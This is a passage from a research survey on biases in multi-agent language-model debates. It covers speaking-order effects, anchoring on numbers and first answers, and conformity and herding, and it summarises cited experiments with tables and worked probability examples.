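A fixed order can also favour one member of a group. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents scored one another's answers. The agent whose answer always came first received a score 0.39 points higher than when the answers were shuffled and anonymous. Since both the order and the names changed, the order may not account for the whole difference.

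### Changing who speaks first

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran debates in which two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns for four rounds. The majority of the three agents' last answers decided the result. The stronger model spoke either before or after both weaker ones. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairings of weaker and stronger models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and other academic subjects.

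They also had each model answer every question alone. They counted a model as having prevailed when the two models' separate answers differed and the group adopted that model's answer. This happened in about 45% of cases. The table gives percentages.

| Benchmark | Stronger model prevails, speaking first | Stronger model prevails, speaking last | Group accuracy, stronger first | Group accuracy, stronger last |
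|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.2 | 63.2 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| SuperGPQA | 81.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.4 | 73.3 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Average | 79.8 | 58.8 | 68.8 | 66.4 |

The stronger model prevailed more often when it spoke first than when it spoke last for all ten pairings on all four benchmarks, although the difference was tiny for one pairing on AQuA-RAT. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash prevailed over the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 80% of the time when it spoke first and 22% of the time when it spoke last.

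Accuracy scores alone would make these groups look much less sensitive to order than they were. A shift of 21 percentage points in 45% of cases means that the order changed which model prevailed on at least 9% of all questions. Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points, because the stronger model was sometimes wrong, and on some questions both models were. In both orders, the groups were more accurate than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%.

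Xu and colleagues call the effect a first-speaker bias, but when the stronger model spoke last, it also faced two agents that had usually already agreed with each other. Testing a third order, with the stronger model in the middle, would help separate the advantage of going first from the disadvantage of facing a majority.

Speaking order had a larger effect when the two models were closer in ability. On average, the stronger model scored 21 points higher than the weaker one when they answered alone, and speaking first raised its influence by 21 points. Each additional point of difference in ability reduced the effect by about 0.4 points. Extrapolating to models of equal ability gives an effect of about 29 points. That is a guess beyond most of the data, but it suggests that speaking order would also affect groups of identical agents, the usual arrangement in debates.

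### Making the last speaker less agreeable

In one SuperGPQA debate, the question was which criterion engineers use to select the dimensions of a key, the small part that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. When answering alone, the weaker model chose the thickness of the key, and the stronger model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When the stronger model spoke last in the debate, it read two answers of "thickness" and immediately gave the same answer, so the correct answer never entered the discussion.

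Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by prompting agents to have high or low agreeableness, a trait from a standard model of human personality. They told low-agreeableness agents to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". They told high-agreeableness agents to accommodate other views and move towards compromise. The stronger model spoke last in all these debates.

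| Agents with a personality prompt | Stronger model prevails | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Stronger model, low agreeableness | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Stronger model, high agreeableness | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weaker models, low agreeableness | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weaker models, high agreeableness | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Stronger model low, weaker models high | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Giving the stronger model low agreeableness restored nearly half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and most of the lost accuracy. On the question about keys, the stronger model now kept its answer, the diameter of the shaft, and both weaker agents adopted it in the second round. Also making the weaker agents more agreeable gave the stronger model even more influence but lowered accuracy, apparently because the weaker agents contributed less. Varying extraversion in a similar experiment changed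 how much the agents wrote but had no consistent effect on influence.

These results suggest that deference explains part of the effect of speaking order. Xu and colleagues tested the prompt in only one order, so the results don't show that it makes a group's decisions independent of order. The prompt might also make the stronger model prevail more often when that model speaks first, which could leave the difference between the orders unchanged. Using the prompt also requires the designer to know which model is stronger.

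### Rearranging messages that agents have already written

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for answers at the end of the sequence instead. The agents first answered separately, then read one another's answers in a list. Zhang and colleagues used the answer key to put the correct answers last. With ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B and one round of debate, this raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose less, from 87.2% to 90.4%, and qwen-plus's stayed at 94.0%.

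A more extreme test used three logic puzzles about the order of cars, fruit and books. For each puzzle, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, then varied how many of each appeared in the list and in what order. They ran each arrangement 50 times. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Puzzle | 40 correct, then 20 incorrect | 40 correct, then 40 incorrect | 40 incorrect, then 40 correct |
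|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 22% | 0% | 94% |
| Fruit | 32% | 4% | 100% |
| Books | 8% | 2% | 78% |

The last two columns contain the same 80 solutions, so the order alone almost completely determined the result. In the first column, the group usually got the answer wrong even though correct solutions outnumbered incorrect ones two to one. These results come from only three puzzles and a small model, and few real debates have 80 participants. An even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed the same general pattern.

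Comparing a fixed order with a random one would have missed this effect. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two, since a fixed order that doesn't depend on who is right is effectively one of the possible random orders. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) similarly reports 86.9% accuracy for random orders and 87.2% for the usual one, and describes its method as "permutation invariant". But individual decisions could have changed in both directions without much effect on average accuracy.

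Zhang and colleagues propose putting the answer that most agents agree with last. Accuracy on the logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B rose by only 1.6 points, to 72.0%. If the designer also sets a rule for ties, the order depends on the answers rather than on an arbitrary list of agents. But the most popular answer then gets the most influential position as well as the most supporters, so a bias shared by most agents could grow.

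Later messages have the advantage in some experiments and earlier ones in others. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model that combined five answers did better when the most accurate contributors came last. Some of the model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) strongly favoured the first of two arguments. Under one system prompt, a group of Gemma judges had an accuracy of 94.8% when the correct side's argument came first and 29.3% when it came second. The debaters had written their arguments at the same time, so the order could not have changed what they wrote.

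People can also favour the side they hear first. Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

### Why first speakers and last messages can both have an advantage

A tendency to follow whatever was read most recently could explain both the influence of first speakers in Xu and colleagues' study and the influence of last messages in Zhang and colleagues' study. Suppose three agents each start with a different answer and speak once, in turn. Each later speaker reads only the previous message, copies its answer with probability 0.7, and otherwise gives the answer it started with.

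- The first speaker's answer wins a majority 70% of the time, whenever the second speaker copies it.
- The second speaker's answer wins 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), when the second speaker keeps its own answer and the third copies it.
- The third speaker's own answer never wins, because nobody speaks afterwards.
- In the remaining 9% of cases, all three answers differ.

If the three agents instead write their answers separately, and a fourth agent with the same habit reads them in a list, the fourth agent adopts the third answer at least 70% of the time. The advantage moves from the first position to the last, even though the agents' habit is the same.

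As Xu and colleagues point out, a first speaker can change what later messages contain, unlike an answer at the top of a finished list. Their debates had four rounds, so the last speaker's message did reach the others, but earlier messages might already have changed the answer that the agent would have given alone.

This suggests that designers who let agents take turns could have every agent write down an answer before reading any others. Speaking order can then no longer erase that answer from the discussion. The order of the list still matters, but the designer can give each agent a different random order. The group's distribution of decisions would then not depend on the order in which the designer listed the agents, although any single decision could still depend on the random orders drawn.

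The aggregation rule can also give the last speaker more influence, which Xu and colleagues' majority vote did not. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three models work in a chain, and the last one is most responsible for the answer. When each model saw only part of the earlier work, the two orders that ended with the smallest model scored 48% and 56% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the other four scored between 74% and 78%.

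### Debates in which speaking order matters less

Later speakers can benefit from knowing what the others want. In *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), three agents planned a trip, and each took every speaking position in turn. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first. Later speakers could use earlier proposals and votes to design a plan that suited everyone. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views. When preferences were aligned, speaking order made no significant difference.

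Agents that have a side to defend may be less likely to follow the first speaker. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents argued over whether a text was relevant to a search query, one starting from the view that it was and another from the view that it wasn't. Among 676 cases that ended in consensus, swapping the speaking order left 96.7% of the decisions unchanged. In the 22 cases where the decision changed, whichever side spoke first won in 8 and whichever side spoke second won in 14, a split that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out debates without consensus may have removed some of the closest cases.

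In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. They ran the debates in all six possible speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of discussion and closing statements. Another model scored every statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a position on the topic.

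Speaking order had a statistically significant effect on average attitudes for three of the four topics: abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three agents tended to lean further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether the first speaker was partisan or neutral.

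The first speaker's effect may fade because discussion corrects an early bias, but the models' own leanings could also explain it. In the main debates, Republican agents generally drifted towards the Democrats' positions, while the other agents moved little. If the underlying model pulls every debate towards the same endpoint, the first speaker's effect will fade even if the agents learn nothing from the discussion. Bandaru and colleagues also found that announcing the closing statement caused an extra shift in attitudes, especially among Republican agents, so some of the convergence may come from that announcement.

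In Okawa's equation, an early majority lasts only if conformity is strong and the agents' own leanings are weak. This may explain why the first speaker's effect faded in these political debates but not in Xu and colleagues' debates. The political agents had identities that continued to favour particular positions, whereas the agents answering multiple-choice questions had no position to defend and could adopt the first answer. In a pilot test by Xu and colleagues, agreement rose sharply in the first few rounds and had largely levelled off by the fourth, so extra rounds would probably have done little to undo the first speaker's advantage.

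## Anchoring on a number or on a first answer

In a discussion, an agent can anchor on a peer's early answer. It can also anchor on an outside number in the prompt, such as a seller's asking price, which every agent sees before the discussion starts. Finally, it can anchor on its own first answer, which stays in its record of the conversation and which the agent rereads before each reply.

Experimenters can separate these influences by controlling the record. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a program asks a model how confident it is that a claim is true, then inserts a two-digit percentage as though the model had given it. The model next reads a peer's view and gives an updated figure. In the control condition, it reads only "Please reconsider your estimate." The experimenter picks the first number, so if the updated figures follow it, the model's prior opinion of the claim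 can't be the reason.

### Measuring the pull of a number

The usual measure of anchoring comes from a 1995 experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reconstructs for language models. One group of students estimated 15 uncertain quantities without any anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman took a low and a high anchor for each quantity from the spread of those estimates. Students in another group said whether the quantity was higher or lower than one of the anchors, and then gave their own estimates. The anchoring index is

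index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the estimates didn't depend on which anchor people saw, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

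Huang and colleagues asked 11 models 60 questions of this kind, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They asked most models each question 100 times with each anchor. Average indices ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 0.62 for a Llama model with one billion parameters. These averages are somewhat inflated because they ignore the sign of each index, so random differences between the two sets of answers also count as anchoring. The models are also old now.

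### Models ignore anchors when they know the answer

Newer results vary much more. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 factual questions and told the models that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, so the two differed by a factor of 2.25. Jhang calculated the index from logarithms to compare ratios rather than differences. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.039, so its estimates typically differed by about 3% between the two anchors. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.946, so its estimates differed by a factor of about 2.15.

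The larger models' results do not show that they resist anchors in general. In a pilot, gpt-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers that Jhang downgraded the planned anchoring tests for them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that such knowledge makes a large difference. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly 0. On questions about invented quantities, which it could not have known, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, about twice the human figure. Telling the model which psychological effect the question tested did not reduce the anchoring.

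The result for invented quantities may be rational. If a model has no other information about a quantity, it could reasonably treat the only number in the question as a hint. The same leakage of information complicates framing experiments, and Jhang's random-number generator is a sensible way to limit it.

Anchors can also affect tasks where the model could work out the answer from the text it is given. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models looked for errors in passages, and some prompts stated how many errors there were. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the stated number closely, even when it was wrong. Two Gemini models followed it much less, but they also tended to report too few errors whatever the prompt said, so their apparent resistance to the anchor may just reflect this underreporting.

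### What a group does to a planted number

Majority voting can more than double a framing gap, but averaging estimates can't amplify an anchor's effect this way. If a high anchor raises every member's estimate by 50, the group's mean and median also rise by 50, and the index doesn't change. Averaging also reduces random error, so the group gives its anchored estimate more consistently than any member would.

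The choice between the average and the median matters when only some members know the answer. Suppose two of three members know it and the third repeats whatever anchor it saw. The median then has an index of 0, and the average has an index of one third. If only one member knows the answer and the other two repeat the anchor, the median has an index of 1 and the average has an index of two thirds. The median behaves like a majority vote. Discussion could do better than either method if the member who knows the answer can convince the others.

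To find out whether it does, an experimenter could show the same high and low anchors to single models, to groups that only pool their estimates, and to groups that talk. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) made a similar comparison for ordinary estimation errors. Models looked at 14 photographs of a glass jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held. The average of twelve estimates, each agreed on by a group of three, was much closer to the truth than the average of 36 individual estimates. The agreed estimates were also slightly better than those of models that had seen one another's numbers without discussing them, so talking evidently helped beyond exposure to other numbers. However, a planted anchor pushes every member the same way, which leaves the group less disagreement to discuss than when models misread a photograph in different ways.

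Psychologists have compared anchoring in individuals and groups of people for decades. Whyte and Sebenius (1997), in *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment*, examined the effect of several anchors at once. *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts* reports that groups were susceptible to anchors in much the same way as individuals, although discussion moved people's choices further from the anchor. In *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions*, people decided how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Groups of three were as likely to anchor as individuals but made fewer errors.

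de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu (2018), in *The anchoring-bias in groups*, looked for the point at which the anchor enters. In three experiments, cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors, and the effect was smaller when members had to account for how they reached the decision or were motivated to compete. The anchor worked by shaping each person's early preference. De Wilde and colleagues found no evidence that it also distorted which information members shared. If groups of models work the same way, most of the damage is done before anyone speaks, and the question is whether members later give up the answers they started with.

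### Agents that argue but keep their answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured this directly. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 multiple-choice survey questions about political and social issues, none of which has a correct answer. Some committees were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined different GPT-5.6 models, and others drew on GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from three different developers.

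Each member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph to support it. The members then replied to one another, for four turns in pairs and five in committees of three. Before each reply, Qian gave the member a friendly instruction (seek common ground), a hostile one (stress-test every position and agree only for a substantive reason) or no instruction about tone. With each reply, the member also recorded its current option and position and how far it agreed with the message it was answering, but the other members saw only the reply.

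Qian compared five measures:

- **Reported agreement.** Members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, depending on the committee, and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones.
- **Agreement in the text.** Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the replies without seeing the members' own ratings or instructions. It gave the same rating as the member 81.8% to 92.2% of the time, so tone changed what members wrote as well as how they labelled it.
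- **Changes at each turn.** In pairs, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Most who kept disagreeing with a peer's objection also kept their option. Those who strongly agreed with the objection switched in 55% to 100% of cases, but there were only 55 such turns.
- **Strength of the position.** Qian could read the answer probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The option a member already held had an average probability above 90% and barely moved between turns. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B usually went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier paragraph, while Inkling hardly changed.
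- **Change from start to finish.** Members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

The table sets the first measure beside the last, in percentages.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Same option at start and finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 94.6 |
| Two, same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 92.2 |
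| Two, mixed families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 94.5 |
| Three, same model | 96.3 | 92.4 | 14.0 | 95.8 |
| Three, same family | 83.6 | 76.3 | 15.2 | 96.3 |
| Three, mixed families | 70.7 | 64.7 | 9.5 | 96.6 |

Some of this stability has causes other than anchoring. Members strongly agreed with most messages even without an instruction about tone, so many probably held the same view from the start and had no reason to change it. A model might also keep its answer because it would give that answer every time it was asked.

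The best sign of anchoring on a first answer is a jump in probability that Qian left out of the averages. After reading only the question, Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it later chose a probability of 45.9%. Once its own answer was in the record, that probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the jump to the act of stating an answer, but by then the record also contained the peer's answer, which often supported the same view. Qian also took these readings with the models' reasoning switched off, so the first reading may show a quick guess rather than the conclusion the model would have reached by reasoning.

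Whatever the cause, a frame that shaped the first answers could affect the answers after such a discussion almost as much. Suppose members choose the sure program 70% of the time under one wording of the disease problem and 30% under the other, and 8% of them change their answer during the discussion. Each share can move by at most 8 points, so the members' framing gap can fall from 0.40 to no lower than 0.24. If every member is equally likely to switch, it falls only to about 0.34. A vote after the discussion would then give much the same result as one before it. A reader of a hostile transcript would still find plenty of objections, and might wrongly infer that the group had examined the frame and found it harmless.

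Members might change their answers more often if someone pointed out that the wording had misled them, but this is an extrapolation, because Qian never reworded a question. In one of Qian's debates, a member switched after a peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests giving members different information, because members with the same prompt and knowledge rarely have anything new to tell each other.

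### The jury from *12 Angry Men*

*12 Angry AI Agents*, a jury simulation, found similar rigidity in agents with much more to disagree about. It uses twelve agents to recreate the case from the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of murder. Each agent's prompt describes a juror from the film, including his biases, his way of speaking and the arguments he should raise. In most runs, the prompt also assigns him his initial vote from the film. The jurors voted every twelve turns. A run ended when they were unanimous, or without a verdict if three votes in a row brought no changes.

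All twelve jurors in a run used the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama-4-Scout. Each model had three runs under each of three conditions. The table gives the average number of vote changes per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned starting votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Assigned votes, plus an instruction to stay open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended without a verdict. The other, a Llama-4-Scout run with no assigned votes, ended in an acquittal after 64 turns. The jurors kept citing the evidence and acknowledging counterarguments, but seldom changed their votes.

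The study attributes the rigidity to anchoring and suggests that GPT-4o may have been more rigid because it had more training from human feedback. The claim about training goes well beyond the evidence, since the two models differ in many other ways and each condition had only three runs. The anchoring explanation is also uncertain, because an agent told to play a stubborn, prejudiced juror may be following its instructions when it refuses to change its position. The film is fiction, so it is a poor guide to how often real jurors change their minds.

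Under the unanimity rule, many votes can change without the jury reaching a verdict, as happened in Llama-4-Scout's open-minded juries. If an experimenter reworded the case and the jury hung under both wordings, the group's framing gap would be zero, even if the wording had changed half the jurors' votes.

### Can discussion break an anchor?

If agents only averaged their estimates with one another's, the group could never move outside the range of its first estimates. A group that started with 700, 750 and 800 would stay between 700 and 800, even if the true value were 600. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether real discussions stay within that range. Three agents ranked possible diseases for a set of symptoms. In each of five rounds, each agent then read one neighbour's latest answer and revised its own. In some discussions, the probability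 of the correct disease rose above the highest value any agent had given it at the start.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a "hidden anchor", by which they mean an agent's underlying belief rather than a number it has read or an answer it has stated. If x is the agent's current probability for a disease, y its neighbour's and b the hidden belief, then

new x = x − α(x − y) − β(x − b)

where α is the pull of the neighbour and β the pull of the belief. For example, let x be 0.5, y 0.4 and b 0.9, with α at 0.2 and β at 0.3. The new probability is 0.5 − 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.60, which is higher than either agent's last answer.

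The evidence for this is strong for only one of the three models tested. Pokharel and Dantu fitted the equation to some runs and used it to predict others. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained an average of 44% of the variation in the agents' changes, compared with about 5% for rules based on averaging. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than those rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Where such a belief exists, it could draw a group away from a misleading anchor if the belief is accurate, but it could also draw the group towards a mistake the model learned in training.

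An earlier experiment used a more direct remedy, an agent assigned to challenge the first answer. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, collected 16 cases in which cognitive biases had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo played every member of a simulated medical team. One junior doctor made a diagnosis, another acted as devil's advocate, and a recorder summarized the discussion. Some teams also had a specialist or a senior doctor, who drew attention to possible biases.

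Each kind of team discussed every case five times. None of the first diagnoses was correct. After discussion, the team of three was right in 51 of 80 runs, the team with a specialist in 55, and the team with a senior doctor in 61. In one case, a young woman had sudden chest pain and a chest X-ray that her doctors had read as normal. The first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, but the team with a senior doctor correctly diagnosed a collapsed lung in all five runs.

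The improvement from 0% to 76% exaggerates what the discussion achieved. Ke and colleagues told the first agent to make swift assumptions and to be open to feedback. They also gave the team credit if either of its final two diagnoses was correct, whereas the first agent had only one attempt. And because the first diagnosis was wrong in every run, an agent could object every time without ever opposing a correct diagnosis. Adding cases with a correct first diagnosis would show how often the devil's advocate leads a team to abandon it.

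Qian's later experiment is much less encouraging about assigned challengers. In 300 cases, Qian secretly told one member of a mixed-family pair to oppose the other's central conclusion. The challengers complied, and 76.0% of the replies to them expressed qualified disagreement, up from 25.7% in the ordinary debates. Yet the challenged members changed their option only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without the intervention. The results probably differ because Ke and colleagues' devil's advocate could point to symptoms that didn't fit the diagnosis. A challenger on an opinion question has no such evidence, and the other member can fairly reply that it has already considered the objection.

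In some settings, agents abandon their first answers, and they can evidently replace them with worse ones from their peers. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the first answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. The groups of agents reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points for ordinary chat models and 44 for models in reasoning mode. When Shao changed the puzzle so that models could not rely on a memorized answer, the groups in reasoning mode agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

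Designers can also change the anchor instead of relying on agents to overcome it. In *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate over bandwidth and computing power in a simulated mobile network. The agents tended to stay close to their opening proposals, which were wastefully high. Drawing the opening proposals at random raised energy savings to as much as 25% of the system's maximum consumption. However, the random proposals were also lower on average than the fixed ones, so the agents may have saved energy by staying close to a lower anchor. Testing a fixed opening proposal that was equally low would show whether the randomness contributed to the savings.

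## Conformity, herding and groupthink among language-model agents

An agent that drops its own answer for a peer's may have learned something. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time on a question with two options. One agent picks A, and two others, working separately, pick B. By Bayes' rule, the odds favour B by 7 to 3, so the first agent should switch. But if one of the peers copied the other, the odds are even and the agent has no reason to switch, even though it might see the same messages in both cases.

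Copies of one model that have read the same wording fall in between. They produce separate answers, but the wording pushes all of them the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An experimenter can't tell whether an agent gives this agreement too much weight just from seeing the agent change its answer.

| | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified updating | A peer's message gives the agent a good reason to revise its answer | Sound arguments and reliable peers move the agent more than bad ones do |
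| Conformity | The agent moves towards an answer because its peers hold it | The agent moves even when the peers' answers carry no evidence |
| Herding | Each agent follows the answers that came before | Later answers stop depending on what those agents would have said alone |
| Groupthink | Pressure for agreement suppresses doubts and alternatives | Agents raise a doubt when alone and leave it out in the group |

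Herding can occur even if every agent updates sensibly. If the first two speakers agree, a third who privately disagrees may reasonably adopt their answer, as in the example above. The fourth speaker then hears three matching answers, although the third answer added no information. A hundred agents could come to agree this way based only on the first two speakers' judgments.

### How each pattern could carry a frame

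Conformity spreads a frame's influence when the agents who resisted it are outnumbered and go along with the majority. Okawa's equation shows how a slight preference in the group can then grow from round to round.

Herding can widen the framing gap. Suppose agents speak in turn and, if alone, would choose the sure program 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. Each gives its own answer until one option leads by two, and every later agent chooses the leading option. If p is the chance that an agent alone chooses the sure program, the chance that the sure program gets this lead is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which is 69% under the first wording and 31% under the second. The framing gap grows from 0.20 to 0.38.

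The gap of 0.38 is still smaller than the 0.47 produced by nine independent votes. Adding independent voters would push the gap towards 1, whereas adding followers leaves it at 0.38. If everyone copied the first speaker, the gap would stay at 0.20. So herding doesn't necessarily make a group more sensitive to wording than a vote would. The bigger danger is that a reader mistakes matching answers from a hundred agents for independent judgments.

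Groupthink would keep a group from correcting a frame. An agent might work out that saving 200 people means letting 400 die, but not tell the agents who missed this because the others already seem to agree.

### Experiments modelled on Asch

In the classic test of conformity, run by Solomon Asch in 1951, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a reference line. The task was easy, but several people working with Asch all gave the same wrong answer first. Participants went along with it about 32% of the time.

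*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts this for language models. The model reads a prompt in which seven earlier participants all chose the same wrong option, then gives its own answer. Models conformed more when the participants were labeled as members of the model's own group, and less when they were labeled as outsiders. Unless the labels indicate who is reliable, this looks more like conformity than weighing evidence.

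In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all the models tested conformed to their peers, but mainly when the peers backed an answer close to the model's own. Peers who backed a far-fetched answer had almost no effect. Ten peers often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less. Ten independent answers should count for more than five, so the models apparently did not treat the peers' answers as independent evidence, although they could also have inferred that the peers had copied one another.

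If the same holds for framing problems, peers should have the most influence when the options are nearly tied, as they are in the disease problem. The effects of wording and peers would then be strongest on the same questions.

As *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* points out, a model in these tests may recognize Asch's famous experiment and produce the behaviour it associates with his participants. Its answers would then reveal little about what it does in an ordinary debate, a weakness that Asch's own tests did not have.

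*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared how language models and people working in groups revised their choices of cards in the same reasoning task. The models followed their peers' current choices more closely than people did, though both also stuck to some extent to their own first choices. Groups did better when conformity spread useful information and worse when it spread mistakes, so how often agents follow their peers doesn't by itself show whether a group is reasoning badly.

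### Following a majority on a meaningless choice

Giving agents nothing to learn is a cleaner way to rule out justified updating. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) assigned each agent one of two meaningless options at random. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, and journalists reported on it, including Öz (2026) in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

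Groups of 50 agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs when the agents ran Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, and in none when they ran Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo. For nearly every model, an agent's chance of choosing an option followed the S-shaped curve in Okawa's equation, and one number, the "majority force", set the curve's steepness. A majority force of 3.75 reproduces GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour. At that value, an agent that sees a 60/40 split joins the majority about 82% of the time.

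Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. More capable models followed majorities more strongly, so using them would not necessarily make a group less prone to conformity.

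An agent with no reason to prefer either option loses nothing by joining the majority, and it may guess that the goal is to agree. The more important question is whether agents also follow the majority when they do prefer one option.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. When 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex, they consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% started in favour of biological sex, some runs ended with self-identification and others with biological sex. When 90% did, virtually every run ended with biological sex. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always settled on renewables, however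 many agents started in favour of fossil fuels.

The starting majority matters only if the majority force is strong enough relative to the model's own preference. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents with fixed opinions and later removed them. On the question of gender, 35 such agents switched a group of 50 to the other side, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On energy, 225 of them produced no lasting change.

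If a frame creates the early majority, the group might likewise stay on that side after someone corrects the wording. Agents would not need to remember the original wording, because they would still see the majority that it produced. Switching to the opposite wording halfway through a discussion would test this. Agents in these experiments saw only a list of positions, and the effect could be weaker in an ordinary debate, where they also read arguments.

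### Groups that reverse their members' preference

Following the majority usually strengthens whatever bias the agents start with. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that groups can also reverse a bias or create one where the agents had none.

Flint and colleagues had agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five turns, and the game continued until all the agents used the same word or time ran out. The experiments tested Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven pairs of words. To make large groups practical to simulate, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after every possible history, and used those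 probabilities to run most of the games.

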